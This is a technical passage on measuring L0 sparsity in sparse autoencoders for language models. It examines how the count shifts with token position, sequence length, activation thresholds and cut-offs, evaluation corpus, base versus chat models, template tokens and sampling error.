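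For reconstruction error there are proper curves. Lieberum and colleagues split the error of their Gemma Scope SAEs by position, with special tokens masked. The curves they show are for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. In all of them the error starts close to zero and rises rapidly over the first few tokens. After that the shape depends on which activations the SAE reconstructs:

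- On attention outputs, the error keeps rising but is essentially flat after 100 tokens.
- On MLP outputs, it peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly.
- On the residual stream, it keeps rising and levels off more gradually than for attention.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention is most useful when it has a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLP layers mostly do local work, such as recognising short phrases. They report similar patterns for other models, layers, widths and sparsities. They also measured how much the SAE's reconstruction harms the model's predictions at each position, but the results were noisy and showed only signs of a slightly smaller effect on the first few tokens.

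These curves show error, and L0 can't be inferred from them. Rising error could mean that later activations are harder to reconstruct and the SAE uses more latents on them, but not enough to keep the error level. It could equally mean that the SAE uses the same number of latents on these harder activations. The near-zero error at the start suggests that a few latents are enough there, but this is a guess. If L0 did follow the attention curve and settle by position 100, an evaluator who used 1,024 tokens would get a value close to the long-run L0, but one who used 64 would not.

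Average error can also change with sequence length for reasons unrelated to ordinary tokens. Researchers often report error as a share of the activations' total variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a single direction can hold nearly all of that variance. In Llama 3.1 8B, it holds 97%, but only 3% without the first position. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, so the reported error is roughly the relative error in all other directions multiplied by their 3% share of the variance.

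In longer sequences, the first token makes up a smaller part of the average. If it supplies nearly all of the variance in that direction, making sequences eight times as long would lower the 97% to about 80%. The reported error would then be six or seven times higher, even though the SAE reconstructs every token as well as before. The Gemma Scope curves avoid this problem because their mask excludes the start marker.

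### GPT-2 Small beyond 128 tokens

Bloom trained the SAEs on sequences of 128 tokens, but GPT-2 Small accepts up to 1,024. This difference caused a long disagreement in the comments on Bloom's post. Bloom had reported that replacing the model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. A commenter evaluated the SAEs for layers 1 and 7 with separate code and found L0 values that agreed with Bloom's, but a much higher prediction loss.

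The commenter wondered whether Bloom had counted padding tokens, which are easy to predict. Bloom suspected that the commenter had used the wrong activations or a different dataset, so the commenter repeated the test on OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had trained on. The loss for layer 1 was still very bad. Then Logan Riggs, another researcher, found the cause. Bloom had evaluated on sequences of 128 tokens and the commenter on sequences of any length. When the commenter limited the length to 128, they reproduced Bloom's results.

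The commenter was unsure what to standardise on. The SAEs did well at the task they were trained for, and the metrics should reflect that, but anyone who applied them to ordinary text would soon have problems. The commenter tentatively proposed reporting the loss both at the training length and at arbitrary lengths. It would make sense to report L0 the same way.

The argument was about prediction loss, but the problem also affects L0. In measurements on OpenWebText sequences of 1,024 tokens, L0 in these SAEs follows a reasonable trend up to position 128 and then climbs steeply, along with the squared error. The early layers, roughly 1 to 4, are the worst affected. Positions after 128 make up 87.5% of a 1,024-token sequence, so an L0 averaged over the whole sequence would mainly describe positions that were absent from the SAE's training data.

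That curve is hard to reconcile with the commenter's first test, in which L0 matched Bloom's values even though the sequences were not limited to 128 tokens. Perhaps only a minority of the sampled tokens came after position 128, enough to worsen the average loss but not to change the average L0 noticeably. No one in the discussion returns to this discrepancy.

The extra latents do not come from large activations, as they do on BOS. Activations late in the sequence have slightly smaller norms than early ones. A better explanation starts from how GPT-2 Small represents position. The model has a separate learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's own vector before the first layer. At that point the activation is exactly a token vector $\mathbf{e}$ plus a position vector $\mathbf{p}_t$, so latent $i$ is active when

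$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}_t + a_i > \theta_i.$$

Training adjusts the weights and biases so that the middle term does no harm for the first 128 position vectors, but it doesn't constrain that term for the other 896.

The layer 0 SAE has 24,576 latents, of which about 50 are positional. These are almost entirely separate from the latents that respond to particular tokens. Most of them cover a range of neighbouring positions, but each of the first few positions has one or more latents to itself. Before the ReLU, a positional latent's value roughly follows a sine wave as position increases, and it rises above zero only once within the first 128 positions.

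Beyond position 128, positional latents for early positions become active again, and latents for particular tokens, which were stable until then, become noisy. Some of these token latents fire on unrelated tokens. For example, one that normally responds to arrows such as "->" also fires on the word fragment "leep" late in a text. These are observations of individual latents in layer 0, not a count of all of them, but extra activations like these would be expected if L0 rose steeply.

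The explanation is less certain for later layers. Activations there are at least ten times as large as at layer 0, so the position vector is only a small part of the encoder's input. The autoencoders for the last layers also do not degrade until around position 200, which would be odd if unfamiliar position vectors were the only cause.

EleutherAI's Pythia models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, and adds nothing to the residual stream. The commenter had trained an SAE on layer 1 of Pythia-70M, also with at most 128 tokens per sequence, and its performance did not collapse on longer text.

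The two SAEs also differed in their training sequences. The commenter had trained on sequences of varying length, with the shorter ones padded on the left, and suggested that this might matter. Another participant thought that learned position vectors and short training sequences together caused the failure, and that changing either would fix it. Nobody in the thread tested the two factors separately, and the comparison with Pythia was of prediction loss, not L0. Still, rotary encoding is standard in current language models, so GPT-2 Small is probably a poor guide to how SAEs trained on those models behave on long texts.

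### Llama Scope on texts of 8,192 tokens

The most useful measurements for current models are in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which released 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, a model that also uses rotary encoding. The paper reports L0 and reconstruction error by position, well beyond the SAEs' training length of 1,024 tokens.

The SAEs were trained with TopK at $k = 50$. He and colleagues then replaced the fixed count with a threshold, set so that 50 latents are active on average across the training distribution. Without this change, L0 would have been 50 at every token position.

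He and colleagues tested two SAEs from layer 15, one with about 32,000 latents and one with about 128,000, on the long-text benchmark L-Eval. They took every document of more than 8,192 tokens and cut it to that length, which left 166 documents with 1.3 million tokens in total. L0 increased from 50 to 55, and the squared error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. They say that the degradation levels off at around 8,192 tokens, and they expect a little extra training on long sequences to reduce it, though they did not try this.

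Even if the count had jumped by five latents to 55 immediately after position 1,024, the mean over all 8,192 positions would be 54.4, or 9% above the value at the training length. A gradual rise would increase the mean by less. This is far milder than the failure on GPT-2 Small, which was also measured at eight times the training length.

Some of the increase in L0 may come from the change of text rather than from length. The threshold was set to give an L0 of 50 on the training text, which came from SlimPajama, a broad collection of web pages, code, books and papers. L-Eval contains different documents. Separating the two effects would require comparing early and late positions within the same documents.

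These SAEs are slightly worse on both sparsity and fidelity on long texts, where they used about 10% more latents and reconstructed the activations less well. An SAE that uses more latents on difficult activations would normally reconstruct them better, moving along its sparsity-fidelity curve.

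## Which latents count as active

Evaluators usually count a latent as active on a token if its value is above zero. This rule does not depend on the scale of the latents, but it counts a latent at 0.0001 the same as one at 50. A higher cut-off excludes such tiny values, but it makes L0 depend on scale, which differs between SAEs and between layers of the same model.

### Learned threshold and counting cut-off

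Let $z_i$ be the pre-activation of latent $i$, $\theta_i$ its learned threshold and $c$ the counting cut-off. The decoder receives $z_i$ if it exceeds $\theta_i$, and zero otherwise. The evaluator then counts the latent if the value passed to the decoder exceeds $c$. For thresholds and cut-offs of zero or more, this gives

$$\text{used by the decoder: } z_i > \theta_i, \qquad \text{counted in } L_0\text{: } z_i > \max(\theta_i, c).$$

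Raising $\theta_i$ or $c$ can lower L0, but only raising $\theta_i$ also changes the reconstruction. A latent with a value between $\theta_i$ and $c$ therefore contributes to the reconstruction but is not counted in L0.

Such latents can exist only if $c$ is above $\theta_i$. The effect of a cut-off therefore depends on the size of the gap the activation rule leaves between zero and the smallest active value.

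### The gap above zero under each activation rule

In a ReLU SAE, a latent counts as active whenever its pre-activation is positive, however small, so any cut-off above zero can lower the count. The L1 penalty makes this worse by shrinking all activations towards zero. Gao and colleagues measured this shrinkage by keeping the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and re-optimising only the latents' values. For ReLU SAEs, the optimised values were larger on average than the encoder's, but TopK SAEs showed no such bias. The same cut-off would therefore tend to remove more latents from a ReLU SAE than from a TopK SAE, partly because training had shrunk the ReLU SAE's activations.

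A JumpReLU latent is either at zero or above its own threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, cut-offs of 0, 0.01 and 0.3 all count that latent as active on the same inputs. Thresholds differ between latents, so raising the cut-off has no effect until it passes the smallest threshold in the SAE, and then it affects the latents with the lowest thresholds first.

The gap also differs between SAEs. *Sparse but Wrong* finds that, on Gemma 2 2B, the single threshold a BatchTopK SAE uses after training is much higher than the thresholds of JumpReLU SAEs. The BatchTopK threshold falls as L0 rises, as one would expect if a lower threshold lets more latents through. The JumpReLU thresholds increase with L0, perhaps to offset encoder biases that also increase. A cut-off inside the gap of a BatchTopK SAE may therefore lie well above the thresholds of a JumpReLU SAE with the same L0, in which case it would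 make only the JumpReLU SAE look sparser. Part of the difference in thresholds may come from a difference in units. The BatchTopK SAEs have decoder columns of length one, but the sparsity loss for the JumpReLU SAEs multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder column, which suggests that those lengths can vary.

TopK sets all but the $k$ largest pre-activations to zero, so any cut-off between zero and the $k$-th largest gives a count of $k$. Rarely, a token has fewer than $k$ positive pre-activations. If a ReLU follows the selection, the count for that token is below $k$. Without a ReLU, some of the selected values are negative, so the count depends on whether "active" means non-zero, which gives $k$, or above zero, which gives fewer.

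A TopK SAE can also run with a different $k$ after training. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), which introduced the TopK rule that Gao and colleagues use, keeps the $k$ largest values during training but the $\alpha k$ largest when encoding data afterwards. Each token then has $\alpha k$ active latents, not $k$.

### The BatchTopK threshold at inference

After training, a BatchTopK SAE replaces the selection with a fixed threshold, the smallest surviving value averaged over several batches:

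$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{X}}\left[\min\{z_{ij}(\mathbf{X}) : z_{ij}(\mathbf{X}) > 0\}\right]$$

Here $z_{ij}(\mathbf{X})$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$ of batch $\mathbf{X}$ after the selection. All latents share the resulting $\theta$. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens. With $k = 32$ and 12,288 latents, the selection keeps 131,072 of about 50 million values per batch, and each minimum is the smallest value kept.

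The average count on a given batch can be above or below $k$. Suppose $\theta$ is 1.0. If a batch's own minimum was 1.1, it also keeps the values between 1.0 and 1.1, and the average exceeds $k$. If its minimum was 0.9, it loses the values between 0.9 and 1.0, and the average falls below $k$. These errors largely cancel over many batches of similar text. Small values are probably more common than large ones, which would leave the average slightly above $k$, but with 131,072 surviving values per batch, the minimum should hardly vary.

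Systematic differences between training and evaluation can matter more, the most obvious being a difference in the text used. The token mask also has an effect, because the average of $k$ in training covers every token in the batch, including BOS if the training data contain it. Suppose $k$ is 32 and each 128-token sequence has one BOS token with a single active latent. The other 127 tokens must then average 32.2 active latents, so an evaluator who masks BOS would measure 32.2 even if the threshold were perfect. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* estimates its threshold from statistics gathered during training, which could also affect L0 if those statistics come partly from early batches, since the encoder has changed since then.

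Llama Scope set its threshold directly from the mean number of active latents on training text, and L0 still drifted on long documents. A threshold set by averaging batch minima is no more robust to a change of text.

Papers on BatchTopK SAEs make $k$ easy to find, but L0 measured at the fixed threshold is more useful. Bussmann and colleagues plot the distribution of per-token counts without stating the mean. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists a target L0 of 400 for its BatchTopK SAE in a results table, which at least makes clear that the number is a setting. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 64$ to a model that generates molecules, and uses automated tests to confirm that the mean count in a batch equals $k$. These tests check only the batch selection, so they would pass regardless of the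 count at a fixed threshold.

An evaluator can also keep batch selection on during evaluation. The mean L0 over each full batch is then $k$ on any text, but a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in its batch. If a paper reports an L0 of exactly 64 for a BatchTopK SAE, the number is probably the $k$ setting or a result of batch selection, because a mean measured at a fixed threshold would rarely be a whole number.

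### Ten latents at three cut-offs

The first row of this table shows hypothetical values for ten latents of a ReLU SAE on one token. The second row shows the same values multiplied by ten.

| | Values of the ten latents | Above 0 | Above 0.01 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.004, 0.002, 0, 0 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Rescaled | 60, 30, 15, 8, 6, 2, 0.04, 0.02, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

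In the first row, the per-token count is 8, 6 or 3 depending on the cut-off. In the second row, the cut-off of 0.01 removes nothing, and the count above 1 is twice as high. Only the count above zero is the same in both rows.

Both rows can describe the same SAE in different units. Multiplying the encoder's weights and biases by ten and dividing the decoder's columns by ten converts the first row to the second. A JumpReLU SAE would also need its thresholds multiplied by ten. Each latent's value times its decoder column stays the same, so the reconstruction does too. Multiplying only the language model's activations by ten could change which latents are active, as happens on BOS.

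Each latent can have its own factor, so the number of latents above 1 in this example could be anything from 0 to 8 with no effect on the reconstruction. The same freedom causes trouble in training, because an SAE can reduce its L1 penalty by making its latents' values smaller and its decoder columns longer. Bussmann and colleagues describe the standard remedy of holding the decoder columns at length one.

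### Putting cut-offs on a common scale

Even when the decoder's column lengths are fixed, the size of a latent's activation depends on the scale of the model activations being reconstructed. Lieberum and colleagues note that activation norms in Gemma 2 can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. A cut-off of 1, as in the Hugging Face thread on Gemma Scope, can therefore exclude almost no latents at one layer and many at another.

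A cut-off that means the same everywhere has to refer to what a latent contributes to the reconstruction. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's decoder column and $R$ is the typical norm of an ordinary token's activation, an evaluator could count latent $i$ when

$$\frac{f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|}{R} > \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a latent counts as active if its contribution is longer than a thousandth of the length of a typical activation. Rescaling the latents or the units of the activations does not change the ratio of these lengths.

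Raw JumpReLU thresholds can be misleading to compare, as the starting values for two sets of SAEs show. Lieberum and colleagues start each threshold at 0.001, with activations scaled to a mean squared norm of one and decoder columns of length one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) start theirs at 1.0 in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial activations with known features. That is a thousand times higher, but their activations have a mean norm of 28, and they start the latents at a norm of 0.5, which presumably refers to the decoder columns. Rescaled to match Lieberum and colleagues' setup, their threshold is $1.0 \times 0.5 / 28$, or about 0.018, which is only 18 times higher. Training then changes the thresholds in both cases.

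Another way to avoid units is to use an angle. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses a cut-off to separate inactive latents that are unrelated to the current activation from those the activation actively suppresses. For JumpReLU SAEs, the learned threshold provides a natural scale for this cut-off. The other SAEs have no such scale, so the paper sets a tolerance of 0.1 on the angle between the encoder direction and the activation, a choice it describes as pragmatic. An angle could also be used to decide which latents are active, but the angle to the encoder direction is less informative about the reconstruction than the length of the decoder's contribution.

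A fixed cut-off can also make a change of scale look like a loss of sparsity. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which activations spread out a little more with each generation of training. Each principal component of the activations (a direction of variation in the data) follows a normal distribution around zero and counts as active when its size exceeds a fixed $\tau$. If its standard deviation is $s$, the probability of being active is

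$$p = 2\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\tau}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\tau = 2$ and $s = 1$, a component is active 4.6% of the time. Doubling $s$ raises this to 31.7%. The average number of active components would rise almost sevenfold, although the best linear dictionary for these activations has not changed. At $\tau = 0$ the spread would have no effect. These components are not SAE latents, but the calculation shows why a rise in L0 at a positive cut-off is ambiguous when the activations have also grown.

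### Arguments for and against a positive cut-off

The main reason to leave out tiny values is that they may be noise. Gao and colleagues report some evidence for this in ReLU SAEs. They used an automated method to describe each latent by short token patterns, then measured the share of the latent's activations that those patterns predicted. At the same dictionary size and a similar L0, this share was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK SAEs as for ReLU SAEs, and the patterns were only slightly less precise. They take this as a sign that TopK SAEs have fewer spurious activations, and say that TopK helps by effectively setting small values to zero. This evidence is indirect because it compares SAEs trained in different ways rather than testing the small values within one SAE.

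The smallest values may also make no practical difference to the reconstruction. If the decoder columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the squared length of the latents' combined contribution in the first row of the table is the sum of the squared values, or 48.3. The two values below 0.01 add only 0.00002 to this sum, but including them raises the per-token count by a third, from 6 to 8.

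The argument against counting only values above 1 is that the decoder still uses every value above the learned threshold. A results table that pairs that count with the error of the full reconstruction is misleading, because the three latents counted could not achieve that error alone. In the example, the values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 supply 1.04 of the 48.3, about 2%, but dropping them can increase the error by a much larger percentage. If the full reconstruction leaves a squared error of 5, perpendicular to the columns in use, dropping every value below 1 raises the error to about 6, or by a fifth.

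Many small values can also add up. A thousand latents at 0.05 each would contribute 2.5 to the squared length if their columns were perpendicular, and far more if the columns pointed in similar directions.

A small value can be a real activation rather than noise. In one experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how much a feature's strength differs between occurrences. When it differed widely, every type of SAE became worse at detecting features. They explain this by saying that weak but real activations are hard to tell apart from interference between overlapping feature directions. A cut-off based on size alone would discard some of each. They themselves count a latent as active whenever its value is above zero.

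### Recomputing the reconstruction at each cut-off

An evaluator can settle the matter for a given SAE by applying the cut-off to the decoder as well as to the count. For each value of $c$, this means computing

$$L_0(c) = \mathbb{E}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f_i > c], \qquad E(c) = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_{i:\,f_i > c} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|^2.$$

If $L_0(c)$ falls steeply just above zero while the error $E(c)$ hardly changes, the small values contributed little to the reconstruction, and the lower L0 is a fair description. If the error rises immediately, the reconstruction depended on them. In the ten-latent example, the valid pairs of count and error are 8 and 5, 6 and 5, and 3 and 6. Computing both at the same $c$ rules out the misleading pair, a count of 3 with an error of 5. For a JumpReLU SAE, both quantities stay flat until $c$ passes the smallest learned threshold.

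Plotting $E(c)$ against $L_0(c)$ removes the cut-off $c$ from the axes, so multiplying all latents by the same factor doesn't change the curve. Using a different factor for each latent would still change the order in which latents drop out, so the evaluator should rank them by $f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ if the decoder columns differ in length.

Gao and colleagues drew curves of this kind by replacing the activation rule after training, either with TopK at a different $k$ or with a fixed threshold, and recomputing the error each time. For ReLU SAEs, the two replacements gave matching curves. Training with a weak L1 penalty and truncating afterwards was sometimes better than training with a stronger penalty to reach a similar L0. This supports leaving small values out of the L0 count for some ReLU SAEs, provided they are also removed from the decoder's input.

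For SAEs trained with TopK, a fixed threshold and TopK give the same error at the same L0 only below the training $k$. Above it, the fixed threshold gives a larger error. As $k$ is raised past its training value, the error under TopK falls slightly, then rises substantially. Adding a second term to the training loss, computed at four times $k$ and given an eighth of the weight, made the two methods' errors nearly equal at the same L0.

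The effect on the language model's predictions was milder than the effect on squared error. Gao and colleagues also found that prediction loss and squared error, which usually track each other closely, can stop doing so when $k$ changes after training. A complete comparison would therefore also recompute the prediction loss at each cut-off.

### Numerical precision

Rounding can also change which latents are active, because it can move a pre-activation very close to the threshold to the other side. Researchers often run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs in 32-bit precision, then compared the curves of prediction loss against L0 in both formats and found a negligible difference. For the bfloat16 curves, they converted the language model's weights as well as the SAE's.

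This is reassuring for comparisons between curves, but it does not quite show that each SAE keeps its L0. If rounding raised an SAE's L0 and lowered its loss to match, its point would move along the curve and the curve would look the same. A large shift seems unlikely, because rounding should push about as many latents over the threshold as under it. The test also covers only JumpReLU SAEs. In a ReLU SAE the threshold is zero, so the latents that rounding switches on or off have values close to zero. Switching them would change the number of latents above zero but hardly affect the reconstruction.

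## Evaluation text and the model it is run through

L0 depends on the evaluation text and on the version of the language model that processes it. With the SAE fixed, changing one of these sometimes barely affects L0 and sometimes triples it. A difference in text or model probably also explains the remaining gap in the Hugging Face thread, where an SAE labelled with an L0 of 68 averaged 105 active latents on a chat model even with the first token excluded.

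### Why different text can change the count

L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, and those frequencies depend on the text. A latent for closing brackets fires often in source code and hardly ever in a parliamentary debate. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) measures this for languages. For each latent $i$ it computes $p_i^{(k)}$, the share of tokens in language $k$'s corpus on which the latent is active, and uses these shares to find latents that belong to particular languages. Adding them up over all latents would give the L0 for that language, and the L0 of a mixed corpus is a weighted average:

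$$L_0^{(k)} = \sum_i p_i^{(k)}, \qquad L_0 = \sum_k w_k\,L_0^{(k)},$$

where $w_k$ is the share of tokens that come from part $k$ of the corpus. The parts can equally be topics or formats.

Different text can activate different latents without activating more of them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* put up to five adjectives before a noun and recorded the latents active on the noun. Some of the original latents dropped out, even though the noun kept its meaning, as "shovel" does in "yellow shovel". If an equal number of new latents replace the lost ones, L0 stays the same.

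Whether L0 will rise or fall on unfamiliar text is hard to predict. An SAE without a latent for some legal formula in Finnish might approximate it with several loosely related latents, which would raise L0. It's also possible that no latent would pass the threshold, which would lower L0 and leave a larger reconstruction error.

### One SAE on two corpora

The cleanest measurements are in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a follow-up to the work on base and chat models by Kissane and colleagues. It compares two ReLU SAEs trained with identical settings on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile and the other using LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. It evaluates both SAEs on both corpora, with Qwen's chat formatting around every text.

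| SAE trained on | L0 on the Pile | L0 on LmSys | Variance explained on the Pile | Variance explained on LmSys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | 63 | 75 | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| LmSys | 71 | 57 | 74.2% | 81.2% |

Each SAE uses more latents on the corpus it was not trained on, by 19% for the Pile SAE and 25% for the LmSys SAE, and reconstructs that corpus less well. Each is also the sparser of the two on its own training corpus, so which one looks sparser on a mixture depends on the proportions. By the weighted average above, the two SAEs would tie at an L0 of about 67 if 31% of the tokens came from LmSys, and the LmSys SAE would look sparser if the share were higher.

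The researchers trained only one SAE per corpus, on one small model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other cases.

Comparisons between languages are harder to find. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) lists L0 values of 288 for English, 268 for Chinese and 220 for Arabic on one spatial reasoning task. The paper lists its training data per language, at 2,000 task instances each, and the results appear to come from a separate SAE for each language. The differences in L0 could therefore come from training as easily as from the language.

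Lieberum and colleagues ran the same Gemma Scope SAEs on different subsets of the Pile and measured how much the SAEs raised the model's prediction loss. The rise was smallest on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of exercises, and largest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suggest that this is because the mathematics is especially formulaic and the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. These results don't show whether L0 is also higher on Europarl.

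Inserting an SAE's reconstruction can raise the loss by very different amounts at the same L0. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, He et al. found that it raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model but by only 0.090 on the chat-tuned model with chat data, with no change in L0. They attribute the smaller increase to chat tasks being more robust to the SAE's errors.

### Base SAEs on chat models

Companies turn a base model into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights and therefore its activations. Training a new SAE for every fine-tuned model is expensive, so researchers often apply the base model's SAE to the chat model. Kissane and colleagues tested this in both directions on three pairs of models. They ran 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile through each model, without chat formatting, and left out the tokens with extreme norms. The resulting L0 values are:

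| Model pair | Base SAE on base model | Base SAE on chat model | Chat SAE on chat model | Chat SAE on base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 126 | 101 | 72 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 22 | 18 | 27 | 44 |
| Gemma v1 2B | 39 | 219 | 60 | 6,928 |

For Mistral, running the base model's SAE on the chat model raises L0 by 33%, and running the chat model's SAE on the base model lowers it by 29%. Larger activations in the chat model would produce both changes, because they would push more latents over the thresholds the base SAE learned, while the base model's smaller activations would leave more latents below the chat SAE's thresholds.

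The changes are reversed for Qwen. Its base SAE uses 18% fewer latents on the chat model, and its chat SAE uses 63% more on the base model. Running a base SAE on a chat model therefore does not always raise its L0. If scale is the reason, Qwen's base model has the larger activations at that layer.

When the SAEs in the previous experiment were evaluated on each other's corpora, L0 rose in both cases. Unfamiliar activations seem to explain this better than a difference in scale, which alone should lower one of the two values. This test is only a rough diagnostic, since both effects can occur at once.

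On Gemma v1 2B, by contrast, the chat SAE activates 21% of its dictionary on the base model, and its reconstruction is far worse than always guessing the mean activation. An L0 in the thousands mostly means that the SAE doesn't work on that model. Kissane and colleagues found that fine-tuning had changed this model's weights an unusual amount. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer*, a separate project, also found a large drop in quality for base SAEs on a fine-tuned Gemma 2B, but reasonable results on Mistral 7B.

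A little extra training can remove much of the mismatch. Kissane and colleagues trained the Mistral base SAE on 5 million more activations, taken from the chat model. An SAE trained from scratch used 800 million tokens. With extreme tokens included in the average, the base SAE's L0 on the chat model fell from 170 to 86. The chat SAE trained from scratch had an L0 of 101 and explained slightly more of the variance (69.4%, compared with 65.4% for the fine-tuned base SAE).

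He and colleagues found much less change on Llama. They applied 64 base SAEs, two for each layer, to the chat-tuned model on 4,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset. L0 increased noticeably only at the final layer. Their plot has a logarithmic axis that runs to 1,000, so a rise of a few latents would be hard to see, but a 50% jump would be visible.

An evaluator with the right SAE and model can still get misleading results by reading activations from the wrong layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this mistake with a base SAE on the chat-tuned Qwen3 1.7B. An initial check used a stored activation from four blocks too early, and the SAE appeared to explain 82% of the variance. At the correct layer it explained only 50%. These are reconstruction figures, but an L0 measured at the wrong layer would be just as unreliable.

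### Prompts, responses and template tokens

Chat models normally process conversations, which differ from the web pages and books in a pretraining corpus. Kissane and colleagues took about 50 instructions from Alpaca, an instruction dataset, and had the chat model answer them. They measured L0 separately on the user prompts and the model's responses, again excluding extreme tokens. The table compares these values with the Pile results, omitting the Gemma base SAE because it fails on the chat model.

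| Chat model | SAE trained on | Pile | User prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | chat model | 101 | 95 | 168 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | base model | 126 | 147 | 190 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | chat model | 27 | 31 | 43 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | base model | 18 | 58 | 30 |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | chat model | 60 | 66 | 79 |

In every row, L0 is 32% to 67% higher on responses than on the Pile. For the Mistral base SAE, changing the text raises L0 more than changing the model does. L0 rises from 95 to 126 when the chat model replaces the base model on the Pile, and then to 190 when the chat model's responses replace the Pile.

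Mistral predicts its own responses much more accurately than it predicts the Pile, with a loss of 0.16 against 1.70. The chat SAE nevertheless uses 67 more latents on the responses and explains less of the variance, 54% against 69%. The activations on the responses may carry information about the instruction and the planned answer that is rare in the activations an SAE is trained on when its training data is the Pile.

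The largest increase is on user prompts, where the Qwen base SAE's L0 rises from 18 to 58 while the chat SAE's hardly changes. Early tokens might explain part of this, because most of the extreme activations in Qwen's chat model occur in the first ten positions, and short prompts contain a larger share of early tokens than long documents. The norm limit removes the largest of these activations but could miss others just below it.

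Chat templates also add unusual tokens. They wrap each message in fixed markers that show who is speaking and where the turn ends, and these markers can make up a substantial share of a short exchange. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the user prefix when training their chat SAEs but kept the prefix that opens the model's response.

An evaluator who masks only BOS and padding may therefore still count several template markers per conversation. For example, suppose a 100-token conversation has ten markers with 150 active latents each, and its other tokens average 60. The markers raise L0 from 60 to 69. In a 1,000-token conversation, the same markers would raise L0 by less than one.

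Published data on template tokens mostly concern reconstruction. *Breaking the Block* (2025), which proposes a training method for SAEs on chat models, measures squared error on special tokens separately and finds that its method reduces this error. Reporting L0 separately for template tokens would be just as easy.

### Why the thread's SAE averaged 105 instead of 68

ShayanShamsi applied a base SAE to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and asked whether that explained the high counts. Google replied that this was expected, because chat models generally have larger activation norms, so more latents fire. Google also cited the tables by Kissane and colleagues as showing the same thing. The Mistral results fit that account, but the Qwen results on the Pile show the opposite.

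An experiment by Lieberum and colleagues on the same model provides better support. They rescaled the chat model's activations to the average norm of the base model's and applied the base SAEs again, this time to responses generated by the chat model. Each SAE's L0 decreased, so larger norms do activate more latents on Gemma 2 9B. The sparsity-fidelity curve became very slightly worse, which suggests that the extra latents had helped the reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues plot the decrease without stating its size, so it is unclear whether norms could explain the whole gap between 68 and 105.

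A few unusual template tokens cannot explain the high average. In the individual counts posted in the thread, 76 of the 82 tokens after the first have more than 68 active latents, and the average would still be about 100 without the ten highest counts. The user's counting cut-off of 1 cannot explain it either, because it can only have lowered the counts. The prompt was also short, which should have kept the average down if L0 tends to rise with position.

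The evaluation text remains a serious candidate for explaining the 54% gap in the thread. The labelled L0 was measured on text like the SAE's pretraining corpus, while the user ran a single prompt. For the Mistral base SAE, switching from the base model on the Pile to the chat model on user prompts raises L0 from 95 to 147, or 55%. The close match is surely a coincidence, but the Mistral result shows that a gap of this size is unremarkable when the model and text both change. The change of model accounts for 31 of the 52 extra latents, and the change of text accounts for the other 21.

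Google's explanation is therefore probably right in part, but nobody in the thread ran the two experiments that would separate the causes of the gap. Running the user's prompt through the base model would show how much of the gap comes from the text. Rescaling the chat model's activations on the same prompt would then separate the effect of activation norm from other effects of fine-tuning.

### Sampling error

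A single prompt is also a very small sample. The 82 counts in the thread have a standard deviation of 23. If they were independent, the standard error of their mean would be $23/\sqrt{82}$, or about 2.5, and the average would look fairly precise.

However, tokens in the same text are not independent, because they share a topic, language and style. He and colleagues note that activations at different positions in one document tend to be highly correlated. The thread's counts also suggest dependence. They average 97 in the first half of the prompt and 113 in the second, a difference of about three times the standard error it would have if the counts were independent.

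The remedy is to treat each text as one observation. With $n$ independently chosen texts of equal length, the evaluator first computes the mean count within each text. If $s$ is the standard deviation of those means, the standard error of L0 is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A related formula shows how much the usual calculation over tokens understates the error. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the per-token counts, $T$ the number of tokens in each text, and $\rho$ the correlation between the counts of two tokens from the same text. Then

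$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{nT}}\,\sqrt{1 + (T-1)\rho}.$$

The first factor is the standard error for independent tokens, and the second corrects it for correlation.

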